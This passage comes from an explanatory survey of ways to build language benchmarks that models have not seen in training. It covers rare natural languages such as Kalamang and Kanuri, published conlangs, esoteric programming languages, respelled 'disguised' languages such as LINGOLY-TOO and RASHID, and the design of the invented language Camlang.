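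Sánchez and colleagues conclude that this knowledge did not significantly help, because removing the languages' names and background from the problems caused no significant drop for any of the seven models tested. But the test was too small to rule out a useful advantage. For Qwen 3.7 Max, the estimated loss was 11.7 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 23.3 to a gain of 0.6. A model may also recognise a language from its words after the name is removed. Scores did fall significantly on Yélî Dnye, by 5.8 points on average, partly because the name reveals one of the answers, that *dnye* means "language".

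Familiarity with olympiad puzzles seems to have given little advantage. Teams that fine-tuned their small models on past puzzles gained nothing, and the three proprietary models scored no higher on Linguini, a benchmark of older public IOL problems, than on the 2026 set. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.7 on Linguini and 75.1 on the 2026 set. The two sets may differ in difficulty, but there is no sign that leaked problems inflated the Linguini scores.

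Compared with Camlang, the olympiad offers expert graders and a comparison group of 255 people. However, it has only 14 tasks a year, and students usually train on past problems, so each set is fresh only once. Olympiad puzzles test whether a solver can discover rules from examples, usually about one part of a language, whereas Camlang tests whether a solver can apply the supplied rules of a whole language. Fresh puzzles are the better choice for testing whether a model can reason about unfamiliar language at all, because they need no new language and the human comparison is much stronger. Inventing a language is worth the extra work when the evaluator wants to test whether a model can learn from a complete grammar, or needs to control which features the language has.

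### Matching the remedy to the purpose

| Purpose of the evaluation | Suitable remedy | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Compare models on professional knowledge | Private items with recorded sources | Whether one public document contains the answer |
| Test forecasting | Questions still unsettled at the cutoff | The developer's stated cutoff, and web access during the run |
| Find out whether an old benchmark score is inflated | Altered items, scored beside the originals | Whether the edits changed the difficulty or the correct answer |
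| Follow one skill across many generations of models | Items regenerated by a published procedure | Whether developers train on the procedure's output |
| Test whether a model can infer rules from a few examples | Fresh puzzles written by experts | Public descriptions of the languages, and the small number of items |
| Test whether a model can learn a language from a grammar and dictionary | A secret invented language with new content | Controls for length, format and spelling |
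| Measure ability in a particular low-resource language | New items written by its speakers | Leaks through English sources; a score in an invented language is no substitute |

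## Rare natural languages and well-known invented ones

An evaluator who wants a language that models have not learned may not need to invent one. Thousands of natural languages have hardly any text online, and many of them already have a dictionary and a grammar. *Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book* (Shaw, Mee and colleagues, 2025) cites a count of 1,904 languages with a detailed grammar of at least 300 pages. Klingon and other published constructed languages also come with word lists and rules. Using one of these languages saves most of the work of creating a language, but it is suitable only if models have learned nothing useful about it.

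### Kalamang and the grammar book

Fewer than 200 people speak Kalamang, a language of Indonesian New Guinea. In *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book* (2023), Tanzer, Suzgun and colleagues had models translate between Kalamang and English with a linguist's description of the language in the prompt. *Cartridges* (2025) lists the materials: the full grammar as plain text, a bilingual word list and 375 sentence pairs. Two extracts, of about 50,000 and 100,000 tokens, are also available for models whose context windows are too small for the whole book.

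According to Shaw and colleagues, Tanzer's team reported a chrF score of 45.8 for translation into Kalamang, while a linguist who did the same task scored 57.0. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could hold the entire grammar in its prompt, later reached 59.1.

This comparison is weak evidence that a model beat a human expert. Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, point out that each direction had only 50 test sentences, most of them short and easy. The linguist could also learn from the test sentences while working through them. When Google added human ratings, the rater was the same linguist, who was not fluent in Kalamang and graded their own translations alongside the models'.

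The models apparently started with almost no knowledge of the languages. GPT-4.1 scored 17.4 when Shaw and colleagues gave it no materials. Aycock and colleagues measured translation into Kalamang with chrF++, a version of chrF that also counts matching words, and Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 11.0. Replacing each English word with its dictionary equivalent scored 18.9.

### Where the gain came from

Aycock and colleagues split the grammar book into two parts, one with the example translations and word pairs and the other with the linguist's explanations. They then gave Gemini 1.5 Flash different combinations of material and scored it on 100 test sentences.

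| Material in the prompt | Length (thousands of tokens) | Into Kalamang (chrF++) | Into English (chrF++) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations only | 81.3 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Examples and word pairs only | 18.3 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Whole book | 99.6 | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Examples, word list and 400 more sentence pairs | 29.4 | 40.7 | 46.6 |
| Whole book, word list and 400 more sentence pairs | 113.4 | 43.7 | 46.1 |

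The examples took up less than a fifth of the book but produced most of the gain. Adding the explanations made no difference for translation into English. For translation into Kalamang, prompts with the whole book scored 3.6 points higher than prompts with the examples alone, but Aycock and colleagues attribute this to vocabulary. Across all their prompts, the score rose with the share of the test's words that appeared in the prompt, and the explanations include some Kalamang words that the examples lack.

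One of the book's examples shows why the explanations add so little. It begins *bal se sor=at na*, roughly "dog already fish eat", with a note under each word. Without reading any rules, a model can learn from this line the words for "dog" and "fish", that the ending *=at* marks an object, and that the verb comes after the object.

Aycock and colleagues also fine-tuned a translation model with 1.3 billion parameters on the book's sentence pairs, which took an hour on one graphics processor. It scored 34.2 into Kalamang, almost the same as Gemini with the whole book, though it did worse into English. A good Kalamang score is therefore weak evidence that a model can learn a language from a description of its rules. Gemini did make some use of grammatical information in other tasks. When it had to tell a real sentence from one with the words swapped or shuffled, it got the best overall results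 with a list of the main grammatical features of Kalamang and English added to its examples. The list was nearly four times as long as the examples.

Shaw and colleagues found much the same pattern with GPT-4.1. It scored 44.7 with the grammar only, 56.7 with sentence pairs only and 58.2 with both, and the difference between the last two scores is well within the margin of error. Current models are far stronger than either of these models and may benefit more from the grammar's explanations.

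A developer can also raise a model's Kalamang score without training on any Kalamang. In *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation*, Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to translate other languages with dictionary entries, example sentences and grammar passages in the prompt. Its score for translation into Kalamang rose from 25.6 to 34.6 after reinforcement learning, and to 28.6 after ordinary fine-tuning. As with other distributional contamination, whether this gain counts as inflation depends on what the score is supposed to measure.

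### How long a rare language stays unseen

The Kalamang grammar is free to download, and Šnajdr and colleagues note that its publisher licenses the PDF and source files for reuse. *SIEVE* (2026) describes the grammar as essentially the language's only presence on the internet. If a web crawler has collected the book, the model has already trained on the reference material that the evaluator puts in the prompt.

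Using the benchmark spreads the material further. Aycock and colleagues published their processed version of the book and more than 3,000 sentence pairs. *DISCO* (2026) prints a Kalamang phrase that its system had to translate, while *SIEVE* prints no examples, to avoid leaking the benchmark.

A few copies of one book probably teach a model very little, because 100 leaked copies of a test barely changed the scores in Kocyigit and colleagues' experiment with unseen languages. But that experiment used small models, and the low scores without materials come from models released in 2024 and 2025, so evaluators should test every new model without the materials. If a model scores no better than word-for-word substitution, it cannot translate the language unaided, though it may still have seen the book.

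A safer choice is a language whose grammar book exists only in print. Shaw and colleagues scanned a 373-page grammar of Kanuri from 1981 and corrected the text by hand, reasoning that models could not have trained on a book that nobody had digitised. Kanuri itself is not new to models, since it has about 9.7 million speakers and Google Translate has covered it since 2024. Even so, GPT-4.1 scored only 13.6 without help on 1,000 sentences written for the test.

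With a dictionary and the grammar's sentence pairs, GPT-4.1 rose to 19.2, and a linguist working from the dictionary and the full grammar scored 19.3. Both are far below the Kalamang scores. Part of the gap arises because the new sentences were longer and closer to ordinary use than a grammar book's short examples. On simple sentences from a Kanuri phrasebook, GPT-4.1 reached 32.6, still well below its 56.7 in Kalamang with sentence pairs. Scores in rare languages therefore depend on the test sentences as well as the language, so languages are hard to compare unless the test content is the same.

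Kanuri speakers could also judge the output. They compared each machine translation with a native speaker's version without knowing which was which. On a scale where 100% would mean the two were equally fluent, GPT-4.1 scored no higher than 15%. Aycock and colleagues could not do this for Kalamang because they had no access to proficient speakers. In *RASHID*, Bafna, Shim and colleagues (2026) disguise well-known languages instead, because they see this as a general problem, since the languages that models know least also have the fewest experts and evaluation tools.

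### Twenty-one published conlangs

Published conlangs have enthusiasts, websites and dictionaries, so test material is easier to find. For ConlangBench, Jeong and colleagues collected sentence pairs in 21 of them, choosing languages that have an official language code and an entry in a standard catalogue of the world's languages. Esperanto accounts for almost 21 million of the pairs, and the other 20 languages share about 430,000. Láadan has only 223 pairs, and Dutton World Speedwords has 79.

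The test covered ten open-weight models plus GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, with no dictionary or grammar in the prompt. The open-weight models averaged a chrF++ of 35.2 when translating into English from a posteriori conlangs, whose words come from natural languages, and 14.5 from a priori conlangs, whose words are made from scratch. When they translated from English into the conlangs, the averages were 21.3 and 9.2.

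Part of that gap comes from the metric. Interlingua shares many letters with English, so a model that copies the source sentence earns a fair number of points. Jeong and colleagues therefore calculated how far each group of models scored above a copy of the source.

| Models | Type of conlang | Margin over copying, from English | Margin over copying, into English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight | A priori | −1.8 | 4.5 |
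| Open-weight | A posteriori | 5.9 | 20.1 |
| Proprietary | A priori | 15.6 | 31.1 |
| Proprietary | A posteriori | 22.6 | 33.8 |

When translating into a priori conlangs, the open-weight models did worse than copying the source sentence. When translating into English, the proprietary models beat copying by almost as much on a priori conlangs as on a posteriori ones. They cannot have guessed the made-up words of a priori conlangs from a resemblance to Spanish, so they must have learned a good deal of these languages in training. Asked to translate "A woman is reading" into Klingon, both proprietary models gave the exact reference translation, while the smallest OLMo model answered with the Klingon for "hello".

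#### Exposure and scores

To estimate how much of each conlang a model had seen, Jeong and colleagues took up to 10,000 8-grams per language from their collected text and counted how often each occurred in OLMo 2's public training corpus. Among a posteriori conlangs, languages with more matches tended to have higher translation scores, with correlations of 0.734 and 0.558 in the two directions. A priori conlangs scored about the same regardless of how many matches they had.

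This does not show that exposure to an a priori language is harmless. Only five of the 21 conlangs are a priori, too few to reveal anything but a very strong trend. The proprietary models' results suggest that enough exposure, or a strong enough model, does make a difference. The a posteriori correlation is also hard to attribute to exposure alone, because a language like Interlingua is both common online and easy to read for anyone who knows Spanish or Italian. The 8-gram count also misses any conlang text that Jeong and colleagues had not collected.

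Giving the models a few dictionary entries for each sentence helped more with a priori conlangs than with a posteriori ones. When translating into English, the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5-9B gained an average of 9.8 points on a priori conlangs and 5.1 on a posteriori ones. The 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 gained 8.2 and 6.2. This would be expected if the models could already work out many of the a posteriori words.

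#### What a little training changes

Eight conlangs had more than 20,000 sentence pairs, enough to train on. Jeong and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B separately on each, using up to about a million tokens of translations. The table gives the model's chrF++ scores for six of them.

| Conlang | From English, before | From English, after | Into English, before | Into English, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
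| Klingon | 7.9 | 56.5 | 9.7 | 55.4 |
| Quenya | 8.6 | 68.3 | 19.6 | 74.2 |
| Lojban | 9.0 | 43.5 | 19.0 | 46.3 |
| Toki Pona | 13.3 | 59.6 | 23.2 | 41.1 |
| Esperanto | 49.5 | 54.3 | 60.5 | 63.0 |
| Interlingua | 58.3 | 70.8 | 68.3 | 74.3 |

Performance on Klingon and Quenya, the two a priori languages, barely improved over the first 16,000 tokens and then rose steeply. Some of the gain may come from stock phrases, because the training and test sentences came from the same sources. For several conlangs, those sources include translations of the text in the video game *Minecraft*. All eight training runs together took about seven hours on one graphics processor.

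A million tokens scattered through a pretraining corpus of trillions would teach a model far less than the same tokens do in fine-tuning. But a developer who includes one Klingon dataset in the fine-tuning data could make Klingon useless for testing how that model handles an unknown language. Jeong and colleagues plan to release as much of their collection as they can, which will make it easier to fine-tune on any of the 21 languages.

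#### Which of them could serve as a test

Esperanto and Interlingua are poor choices for a benchmark meant to avoid contamination. Qwen3.5-9B scored above 60 on both when translating into English before any extra training, and fine-tuning added only 2.5 points for Esperanto and 6 for Interlingua. A test in Esperanto is much like a test in any well-documented European language. Interlingua would be a poor choice even for a model that had never seen it, because its vocabulary is largely familiar from other languages.

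A posteriori languages are not always easy for models. Lojban and Volapük take their words from natural languages but alter them so heavily that the resemblance is mostly gone. Models do poorly on both. These two languages have thousands of sentence pairs online, whereas the small a posteriori languages, such as Neo with 86 pairs, have too little text for a reliable score.

The best candidates are a priori conlangs with little parallel text, such as Láadan and Kotava. Kotava is the more practical of the two, with nearly 30,000 dictionary entries but fewer than 5,000 sentence pairs. An evaluator could use it to test whether a small open-weight model can apply a dictionary and grammar, after confirming that without them the model does no better than copying. Someone would have to learn Kotava well enough to write new test sentences, since conlangs generally have no native speakers. Klingon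 might serve for the same small models, but not for GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3 Flash. No published conlang is a safe choice for the strongest models without the same check against copying, and none of the 21 meets the strict definition of an unseen language, because descriptions of them are on the web.

### The same idea in programming languages

Researchers have also tried rare programming languages, where a program can check the answers. *EsoLang-Bench* contains 80 short programming problems to be solved in five esoteric languages, which people design as jokes or puzzles. Brainfuck has eight commands that move along a strip of memory, and a program in Whitespace consists only of spaces, tabs and line breaks. In May 2026, GitHub, the main site for sharing code, had about 685,000 projects tagged Python, 2,028 tagged Brainfuck and 11 tagged Shakespeare, a language whose programs look like plays.

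The *EsoLang-Bench* conference abstract compared scores of 85–95% on standard programming benchmarks with 0–11% on the esoteric tasks. The standard benchmarks contain different problems, so differences in difficulty could have caused part of the gap. A later version ruled this out by setting the same 80 problems in Python and JavaScript, where the top models solved all of them. The best result in an esoteric language was 11.2%, from GPT-5.4 in Befunge-98, whose programs run across a two-dimensional grid. The models had the language's documentation in the prompt, and in some set-ups they could revise their program up to five times after seeing its errors.

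These figures are out of date. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, June 2026) tested coding agents, which are models that can edit files and run programs, on the same problems in four of the languages. It left out Unlambda, whose interpreter was too slow. The agents could test their code as often as they liked and had three attempts at each problem's hidden tests.

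| Language | GPT-5.4, best result without an agent (%) | GPT-5.4 as an agent (%) | Claude Opus 4.6 as an agent (%) | Kimi K2.5 as an agent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | 6.2 | 98.8 | 80.0 | 5.0 |
| Befunge-98 | 11.2 | 100.0 | 80.0 | 6.3 |
| Whitespace | 0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 31.3 |
| Shakespeare | 2.5 | 100.0 | 87.5 | 2.5 |

GPT-5.4 went from almost zero to a nearly perfect score with no new training, so its earlier failures reflected its working conditions more than any fixed limit. As recently as March, the best Brainfuck score listed on the benchmark's website was 13.8%, also achieved by an agent.

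In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, the strongest agents often avoided writing in the rare language. They wrote Python programs that generated the Brainfuck code, which let them name variables and reuse parts. When Sharma and colleagues forbade this, GPT-5.4 solved 29 Brainfuck problems instead of 79, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 27 instead of 64. Written advice to use the method hardly helped weaker agents, but a small library of ready-made Python code raised Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 12 solved problems to 64.

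A model tested in a rare programming language such as Brainfuck can still work out most of the solution in a language it knows well. The same applies to natural languages and conlangs, where a model can look up each word and piece the meaning together in English. This is a fair way to solve the problem, but a high score is then weak evidence that the model is fluent in the tested language.

Sharma and colleagues do not claim that the models had never seen these languages, so exposure is also an open question. Part of the argument that *EsoLang-Bench* resists contamination is that nobody earns money from Brainfuck, so developers have little reason to train on it. Rarity alone does not prevent such training. OpenAI's *Advancing coding in low‑resource programming languages* (October 2026) reports improvements in COBOL, Fortran and Visual Basic, which have much less public code than Python but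 run important systems. Brainfuck has no such use, but once a benchmark becomes well known, developers have a reason to train for a high score on it.

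## Disguising a known language

Almost nobody can check a translation into Kalamang, while languages with plenty of speakers, tools and test data are already well represented in models' training data. An evaluator can avoid both problems by respelling a well-documented language until a model no longer recognises it. This method, called obfuscation, uses a fixed rule to change the letters and leaves the grammar and meanings alone. The simplest rule is a substitution cipher, which always replaces a given letter with the same other letter. If *u* becomes *á*, *n* becomes *f* and *a* becomes *í*, the Spanish word *una* becomes *áfí*.

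### Why the letters cannot be shuffled freely

Turkish has a suffix that means "without", like the English *-less*. It has four forms, and speakers choose one based on the last vowel of the word it attaches to.

| Last vowel | Suffix | Turkish example | The same word, safely respelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| e or i | -siz | *evsiz*, "homeless" | *ovsuz* |
| o or u | -suz | *tuzsuz*, "without salt" | *tüzsüz* |
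| ö or ü | -süz | *sütsüz*, "without milk" | *sıtsız* |
| a or ı | -sız | *tatsız*, "tasteless" | *tetsiz* |

The two vowels in each row are similar in tongue position and lip shape. Speakers pronounce *e* and *i* with the tongue forward and the lips relaxed, and *o* and *u* with the tongue back and the lips rounded. The respelling in the last column keeps the consonants and replaces each pair of vowels with another pair. It changes (e, i) to (o, u), (o, u) to (ö, ü), (ö, ü) to (a, ı), and (a, ı) to (e, i). The new words still follow the original rule. For example, *ovsuz* has an *o* before the suffix and takes *-suz*.

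Suppose a careless evaluator swaps only *a* and *e*. *Evsiz* becomes *avsiz*, while *dilsiz* ("mute") stays the same, so *-siz* now follows *a* and *i*. The pattern still has no exceptions, but the two vowels no longer sound alike. A solver who has seen the suffix after only one of them has no reason to expect it after the other. Only 24 of the 40,320 ways to rearrange eight vowels keep every pair together and in order.

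The Turkish suffix comes from a puzzle that Khouja, Yang and colleagues (2026) use to explain their method in *LINGOLY-TOO*. They wrote separate rules for each puzzle they disguised. In a Somali puzzle, a *t* in a verb ending becomes *d* after the throaty consonants *q*, *c*, *x* and *’*, so those four letters may change places only with one another, and *t* and *d* stay fixed. The rules treat combinations such as *sh* as single letters and leave some words unchanged. For example, many contestants started solving a puzzle on Taa, a language of southern Africa, by guessing that *bòkòsè* was borrowed from "box", a clue that respelling would have removed.

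### Olympiad puzzles in disguise

Khouja and colleagues built the LINGOLY-TOO benchmark from 82 puzzles, with 1,005 sub-questions, from the United Kingdom Linguistics Olympiad, a national contest like the international one. The benchmark includes the original puzzles and up to six respellings of each, for a total of 6,995 sub-questions.

The researchers also replaced the language's name with "Language X" and removed cultural clues. Olympiads seldom go this far. When they disguise a language, they typically swap one common notation for another, such as *aa* for *â*, which defeats a search engine but not someone who knows the language. Two medallists from the International Linguistics Olympiad checked a sample of the researchers' disguised puzzles and confirmed that the same reasoning still solved them.

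An answer is marked correct only if it exactly matches the expected one. One question asks how to say "your iguana" to several people in Ulwa, a language of Nicaragua. The puzzle gives the word for "iguana", *kahma*, and the correct answer is *kahmanama*. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote *kahmana*, which uses the wrong form of "your" in the wrong place but would have earned most of the marks if answers were scored by letter overlap.

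Khouja and colleagues tested 15 model set-ups. The best scores were around 0.59 on the original puzzles, and the best score on the disguised ones was 0.48, by GPT-5. GPT-5 scored 0.81 on the easiest disguised puzzles and below 0.31 on the hardest.

The size of the drop varied by language. Across the models, scores fell by 59 percentage points on the Japanese and Finnish puzzles and by 57 on the Italian one. On the two hardest levels, the drop was significantly larger for languages with more speakers. The number of speakers served as a rough measure of how much text the models had seen. A few disguises raised scores, as in some versions of a Navajo puzzle.

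GPT-5 and the other models in this test date from 2025 or earlier. Current models would probably score well above 0.48, since Sánchez and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.8 reached gold-medal level on new olympiad problems in 2026. They also ran a test without the languages' names and background, but they did not respell the languages, so it covered only the mildest part of such a disguise.

#### Answering without the data

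To test how well models could score without reasoning, Khouja and colleagues removed the example sentences, which made the puzzles unsolvable. GPT-4o still scored 0.08 on the original versions but only 0.02 on the disguised ones. Llama 3.3 70B fell from 0.05 to 0.03. When questions that are easy to guess, such as those with a one-digit answer, were excluded, both models scored about 0.01 on the disguised versions.

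GPT-4o got some answers right simply by translating into Welsh. Without any examples, it correctly translated "A doctor went to Wales" as *Aeth meddyg i Gymru*. After the respelling, ordinary Welsh translations like this were no longer correct answers.

Newer models also answer puzzles they should not be able to solve. Majmudar and Filatova (2026), in *Load-Bearing Context*, gave 53 undisguised puzzles from the same olympiad to Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash. They told the models to rely only on the examples and to reply "N/A" if these were insufficient. With every example removed, the models rarely declined and sometimes answered correctly.

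In their main experiment, Majmudar and Filatova deleted one example from each puzzle, choosing the one whose removal affected the most questions. In a puzzle on Pali, an ancient Indian language, for example, only one example contains *hoti*, "is", and two questions need it. Across this experiment and a second version that deleted a random example, they found 21 puzzles that Gemini judged unsolvable after the deletion but solved at least as well as before. On a Cherokee puzzle, its score rose from 0.70 to 0.90.

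Most of the 21 cases are ties, which are weak evidence. A deletion damages only some of a puzzle's questions, and Gemini may have been getting those wrong already. A model may also rebuild a missing word from related forms elsewhere in the puzzle. Majmudar and Filatova do not claim to distinguish such inference from memory. Running the same deletions on respelled puzzles would help distinguish them, because a model could still infer the missing form but could hardly remember it.

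#### The same puzzles given to people

Respelling might make a puzzle harder even for someone who doesn't know the language. Khouja and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial with 172 adults, all monolingual English speakers with a university degree. Each person got one of six fairly easy puzzles, in either its original or its disguised spelling, and had up to 45 minutes to solve it.

People averaged 21.7% on the original puzzles and 16.0% on the disguised ones. The evidence for a real difference is borderline, with p-values of 0.041 on one test and 0.059 on another. Only half the participants beat random guessing, which would have scored about 9%. On two of the six puzzles, people did slightly better with the disguised version. Khouja and colleagues suspect that the odd-looking spelling made people give up sooner, since those with disguised puzzles tended to spend less time on them.

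On the same six puzzles, the models' average score fell 12.8 points, from 27.8% to 15.0%. If the disguise makes a puzzle as much harder for models as for people, a little under half of this drop comes from added difficulty and the rest from the models losing their knowledge of the language. However, the paper elsewhere gives averages of 45% and 37% for these puzzles and reports that reasoning models lost about as much as people did. The six easy puzzles therefore show little sign that the strongest models benefited from knowing the language. This is not very surprising, since the researchers had chosen obscure languages to stop participants from using Google Translate.

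#### Puzzles that nobody had published

Khouja and colleagues also obtained five puzzles from the 2025 olympiad before they appeared online. They gave these to four models.

| Model | Original spelling | Disguised spelling | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| GPT-4o | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

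All four models did worse on these puzzles once the spelling changed, even though they could not have seen the puzzles in training. Memorisation therefore cannot fully explain why models do better on original spellings. Part of the advantage seems to come from knowing the language or a relative of it. A private test set prevents models from memorising the items but does not remove the advantage of knowing the language, which is the main argument for disguising it.

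This experiment cannot show how large the second advantage is. The four models' average score fell from 0.19 to 0.13, or 6 points. The volunteers, who knew none of the languages, lost almost exactly as much on their easier puzzles. Added difficulty could therefore account for much of the models' drop, and five puzzles are too few to tell. The Japanese, Finnish and Italian results are better evidence that knowledge of a language matters, because a difficulty effect of about 6 points cannot explain a drop of nearly 60. Those puzzles were already public, though, so some models may also have remembered the answers.

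#### Familiar tokens

Respelled words also split into more, shorter tokens because their letter sequences are rare. To test whether this explained the drop, Khouja and colleagues split the puzzle language into single letters for Aya 23, a multilingual model with 35 billion parameters.

| Spelling | Normal tokens | Dash between letters | One token per letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.087 | 0.051 | 0.053 |
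| Disguised | 0.050 | 0.045 | 0.035 |

The researchers conclude that tokens alone do not explain the gap, because splitting the letters did not improve scores on the disguised puzzles. But the gap between the two spellings shrank from 0.037 with normal tokens to 0.006 with dashes and 0.018 with single letters. With its tokens broken up, the model did about as badly on the original spelling as on the disguised one. This could mean that tokens matter more than the researchers allow, or that a model cannot use its knowledge of a language when the words are split up. Aya's scores are also so low that the experiment is weak evidence about stronger models.

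### A cipher for a whole language

RASHID, the framework that Bafna and colleagues published in March 2026, disguises running text instead of puzzles. For a language L with the set of characters Σ, it uses a function χ that pairs every character in Σ with exactly one character in Σ. To disguise a word, the program applies the function to each character in turn:

χ(c₁c₂…cₙ) = χ(c₁)χ(c₂)…χ(cₙ)

No two characters share a replacement, so an inverse function χ⁻¹ recovers the original exactly. The Spanish for "This is an example sentence", *Esta es una frase de ejemplo*, becomes *Okjí ok áfí plíko yo osoñztó*. The prompt introduces the result as Serra, a newly discovered Romance language. When the model writes in Serra, the evaluator converts the text back into Spanish and compares it with a Spanish reference.

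The cipher swaps vowels only with vowels and consonants only with consonants, which avoids unpronounceable strings. In Hindi, Marathi and Telugu, it also shuffles the signs that attach vowels to consonants, swapping them only with one another. The same cipher applies to the dictionary, the examples and the test sentences, so they stay consistent with one another. Bafna and colleagues made ten such languages from German, Turkish, French, Spanish, Telugu, Hindi, Marathi, Vietnamese, Czech and Polish.

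#### Whether a model can break the cipher

The method depends on the model not identifying the disguised language as Spanish. If it could decipher the text, it could use its training in Spanish, and the test would measure codebreaking.

To check this, Bafna and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 150 disguised texts in five of the languages and told it to guess the underlying language and the method of disguise, recover the original text and then translate it. The model often recognised Polish, but it generally mistook French, Turkish, Hindi and Telugu for disguised English. Its attempts to recover the original text scored below 5 BLEU in every language.

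The English translations from this procedure had a mean chrF of 36. GPT-5.1 scored 42 with the same dictionary and examples but no codebreaking instructions, so trying to break the code made the translations worse. When the researchers also removed the dictionary and examples, the score fell to 23, about what the model gets for fluent English unrelated to the text. On the undisguised texts, it scored 61.

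This is good evidence that GPT-5.1 was not reading the text as Spanish in the main experiments, but the cipher is weak. For a 26-letter alphabet with five vowels, there are about 6 × 10²¹ possible ciphers of this kind. A codebreaker does not need to try them all, because each replacement letter appears as often as the letter it stands for. *ALICE* (2025) notes that people solve such puzzles using letter frequencies and common words, and presents a neural network that learns to solve them. *Can Transformers Break Encryption Schemes via In-Context Learning?* (2025) reports that a network trained on such ciphers can work out a new one from examples in its prompt, slightly more accurately than a standard frequency attack.

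Both networks learned from English text and were trained for this one task, whereas GPT-5.1 had neither a known target language nor special training. A current model that can run programs might do much better, as GPT-5.4 did in Brainfuck. The prompts also include a glossary of names, which presumably pairs each disguised name with its ordinary spelling and would therefore reveal some of the letters to a codebreaker. An evaluator who uses this method should repeat the codebreaking check on every new model, with the tools that the model will have in the test.

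#### Adding the materials step by step

The main task was to translate 100 paragraph-length texts per language in each direction between English and the disguised language. Bafna and colleagues first gave GPT-5.1 only the text to translate, and its output was unrelated to that text. They then added materials one at a time and read samples in four of the languages to see what each material contributed.

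| Material added to the prompt | What it improved |
|---|---|
| Dictionary meanings for each word | Gave the model the basic vocabulary |
| Three similar texts with translations | Helped with particular words and kept the output on topic |
| Meanings of each word's base form | Found more words, since a dictionary may list "come" but not "came" |
| Part of speech, tense, number and similar labels | Sometimes settled which meaning of a word was right |
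| A short description of the language's word order and grammar | Put simple phrases in the right order |

Translation into English improved as the materials accumulated, but translation out of English improved only slightly on measures of meaning and barely beat a program that replaced each word with its dictionary equivalent. For example, "in other words" came out in French as *dedans autre mots*, literally "inside other words".

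Even the best results were poor. One measure uses a language model to list the errors in a translation and add up penalty points, 5 for a minor error, 10 for a major one and 25 for a critical one. The total is capped at 25, the worst possible score. With all the materials in the prompt, only 11.9% of translations into English and 1% of translations out of English did better than 25.

The judge can be too strict. Bafna and colleagues checked its verdicts on ordinary French and Marathi translations and found that it sometimes counted small differences in style as errors. But when they read translations out of English themselves, they agreed that most were unusable.

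These results also cast doubt on earlier scores in rare languages. A chrF of 42 into English compares well with models' scores in Kalamang, and researchers could not get speakers to judge the Kalamang translations. In the disguised languages, where such checks were possible, average scores of this size came from mostly unusable translations. The comparison is rough, because the Kalamang sentences were much shorter.

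Bafna and colleagues then used the framework to try ideas that would be expensive to test in a real rare language. To imitate a dictionary that covers nearly every word form, they ran each word of the original text through Google Translate and disguised the results. This raised the score for German into English by more than 10 points on a learned measure of translation quality, but translation out of English stayed poor. Translating through a related language helped with word order. For example, they translated the English into Marathi and had the model translate the Marathi into disguised Hindi. Readers preferred the resulting word order in all three languages they compared.

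They also gave GPT-5.1 multiple-choice questions in the disguised languages. It did best when it translated the question into English before answering. Extra grammar notes did not help it answer directly.

### What a disguise keeps and what it disturbs

A disguise keeps the grammar and meaning of every sentence, and the evaluator can keep using existing data and software. For example, Bafna and colleagues used a standard program to identify each word's base form and part of speech before applying the cipher. An invented language has no such tools until someone builds them.

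The disguise also leaves the content unchanged, so leaked questions can still help a model. LINGOLY-TOO leaves the English half of each puzzle almost unchanged, and numerical and English answers are identical in every version. A model that remembered a published puzzle could recognise it from its English sentences. The control without examples suggests that GPT-4o and Llama gained little this way, but newer models may remember more. The risk is greater for a public multiple-choice test, as with the Chinese translation of MMLU. Evaluators can avoid it by writing new content in the original language and having the program respell it.

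Replacing letters can disrupt patterns that depend on sound. The cipher that Bafna and colleagues used for Turkish turns *e* into *o* and *i* into *ö*, which splits one of the vowel pairs that determine the form of the suffix *-siz*. They acknowledge that random shuffling can damage such vowel patterns and the marking of tone, which matters in Vietnamese. The damage is probably minor for translating paragraphs, where a model can copy whole word forms from the dictionary. But it could make a puzzle about suffixes unsolvable, so LINGOLY-TOO needed rules written by experts for each puzzle, while one general cipher was enough for RASHID.

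A disguise also breaks up familiar tokens and hides any resemblance to related languages. A real rare language usually shares words with others in its family, which can help a model trained on them. Bafna and colleagues removed the resemblance on purpose, to see how well a model learns a language from scratch, so their scores may be lower than the same model would get in an undocumented Romance language. They suggest disguising only some of the words when an evaluator wants to keep the resemblance.

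The method does not work without changes for Chinese characters, which represent meanings as well as sounds. It also cannot produce a grammatical feature that no well-documented language has. Respelled Spanish, for example, keeps the word order, tenses and idioms of Spanish.

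## Writing a new language and a test in it

An evaluator who wants to choose the grammar of a test language has to write the language. Liu and colleagues wrote one called Camlang in 2025, and they describe the steps in enough detail for others to follow. A Cambridge linguistics student who had experience inventing languages led the design, and three other linguistics students from Cambridge and Oxford helped refine it.

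### Choosing the grammar

The team wanted Camlang to be natural, rich, novel and compositional. To be natural, it could use only grammatical features that occur in some human language. To be rich, it needed a range of grammar close to that of a real language. To be novel, it needed a combination of features found in no known language, and its words should not look like words with the same meaning in other languages. To be compositional, it needed rules that combine predictably. Any verb stem can take any verb ending unless the grammar book lists an exception, so a reader can work out whether an unfamiliar word is correct.

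Making a language natural conflicts with making it new and rich. Common combinations of features are natural but not new, and adding unusual features makes a language richer but less natural. Liu and colleagues had no formula for balancing these aims and relied on judgement.

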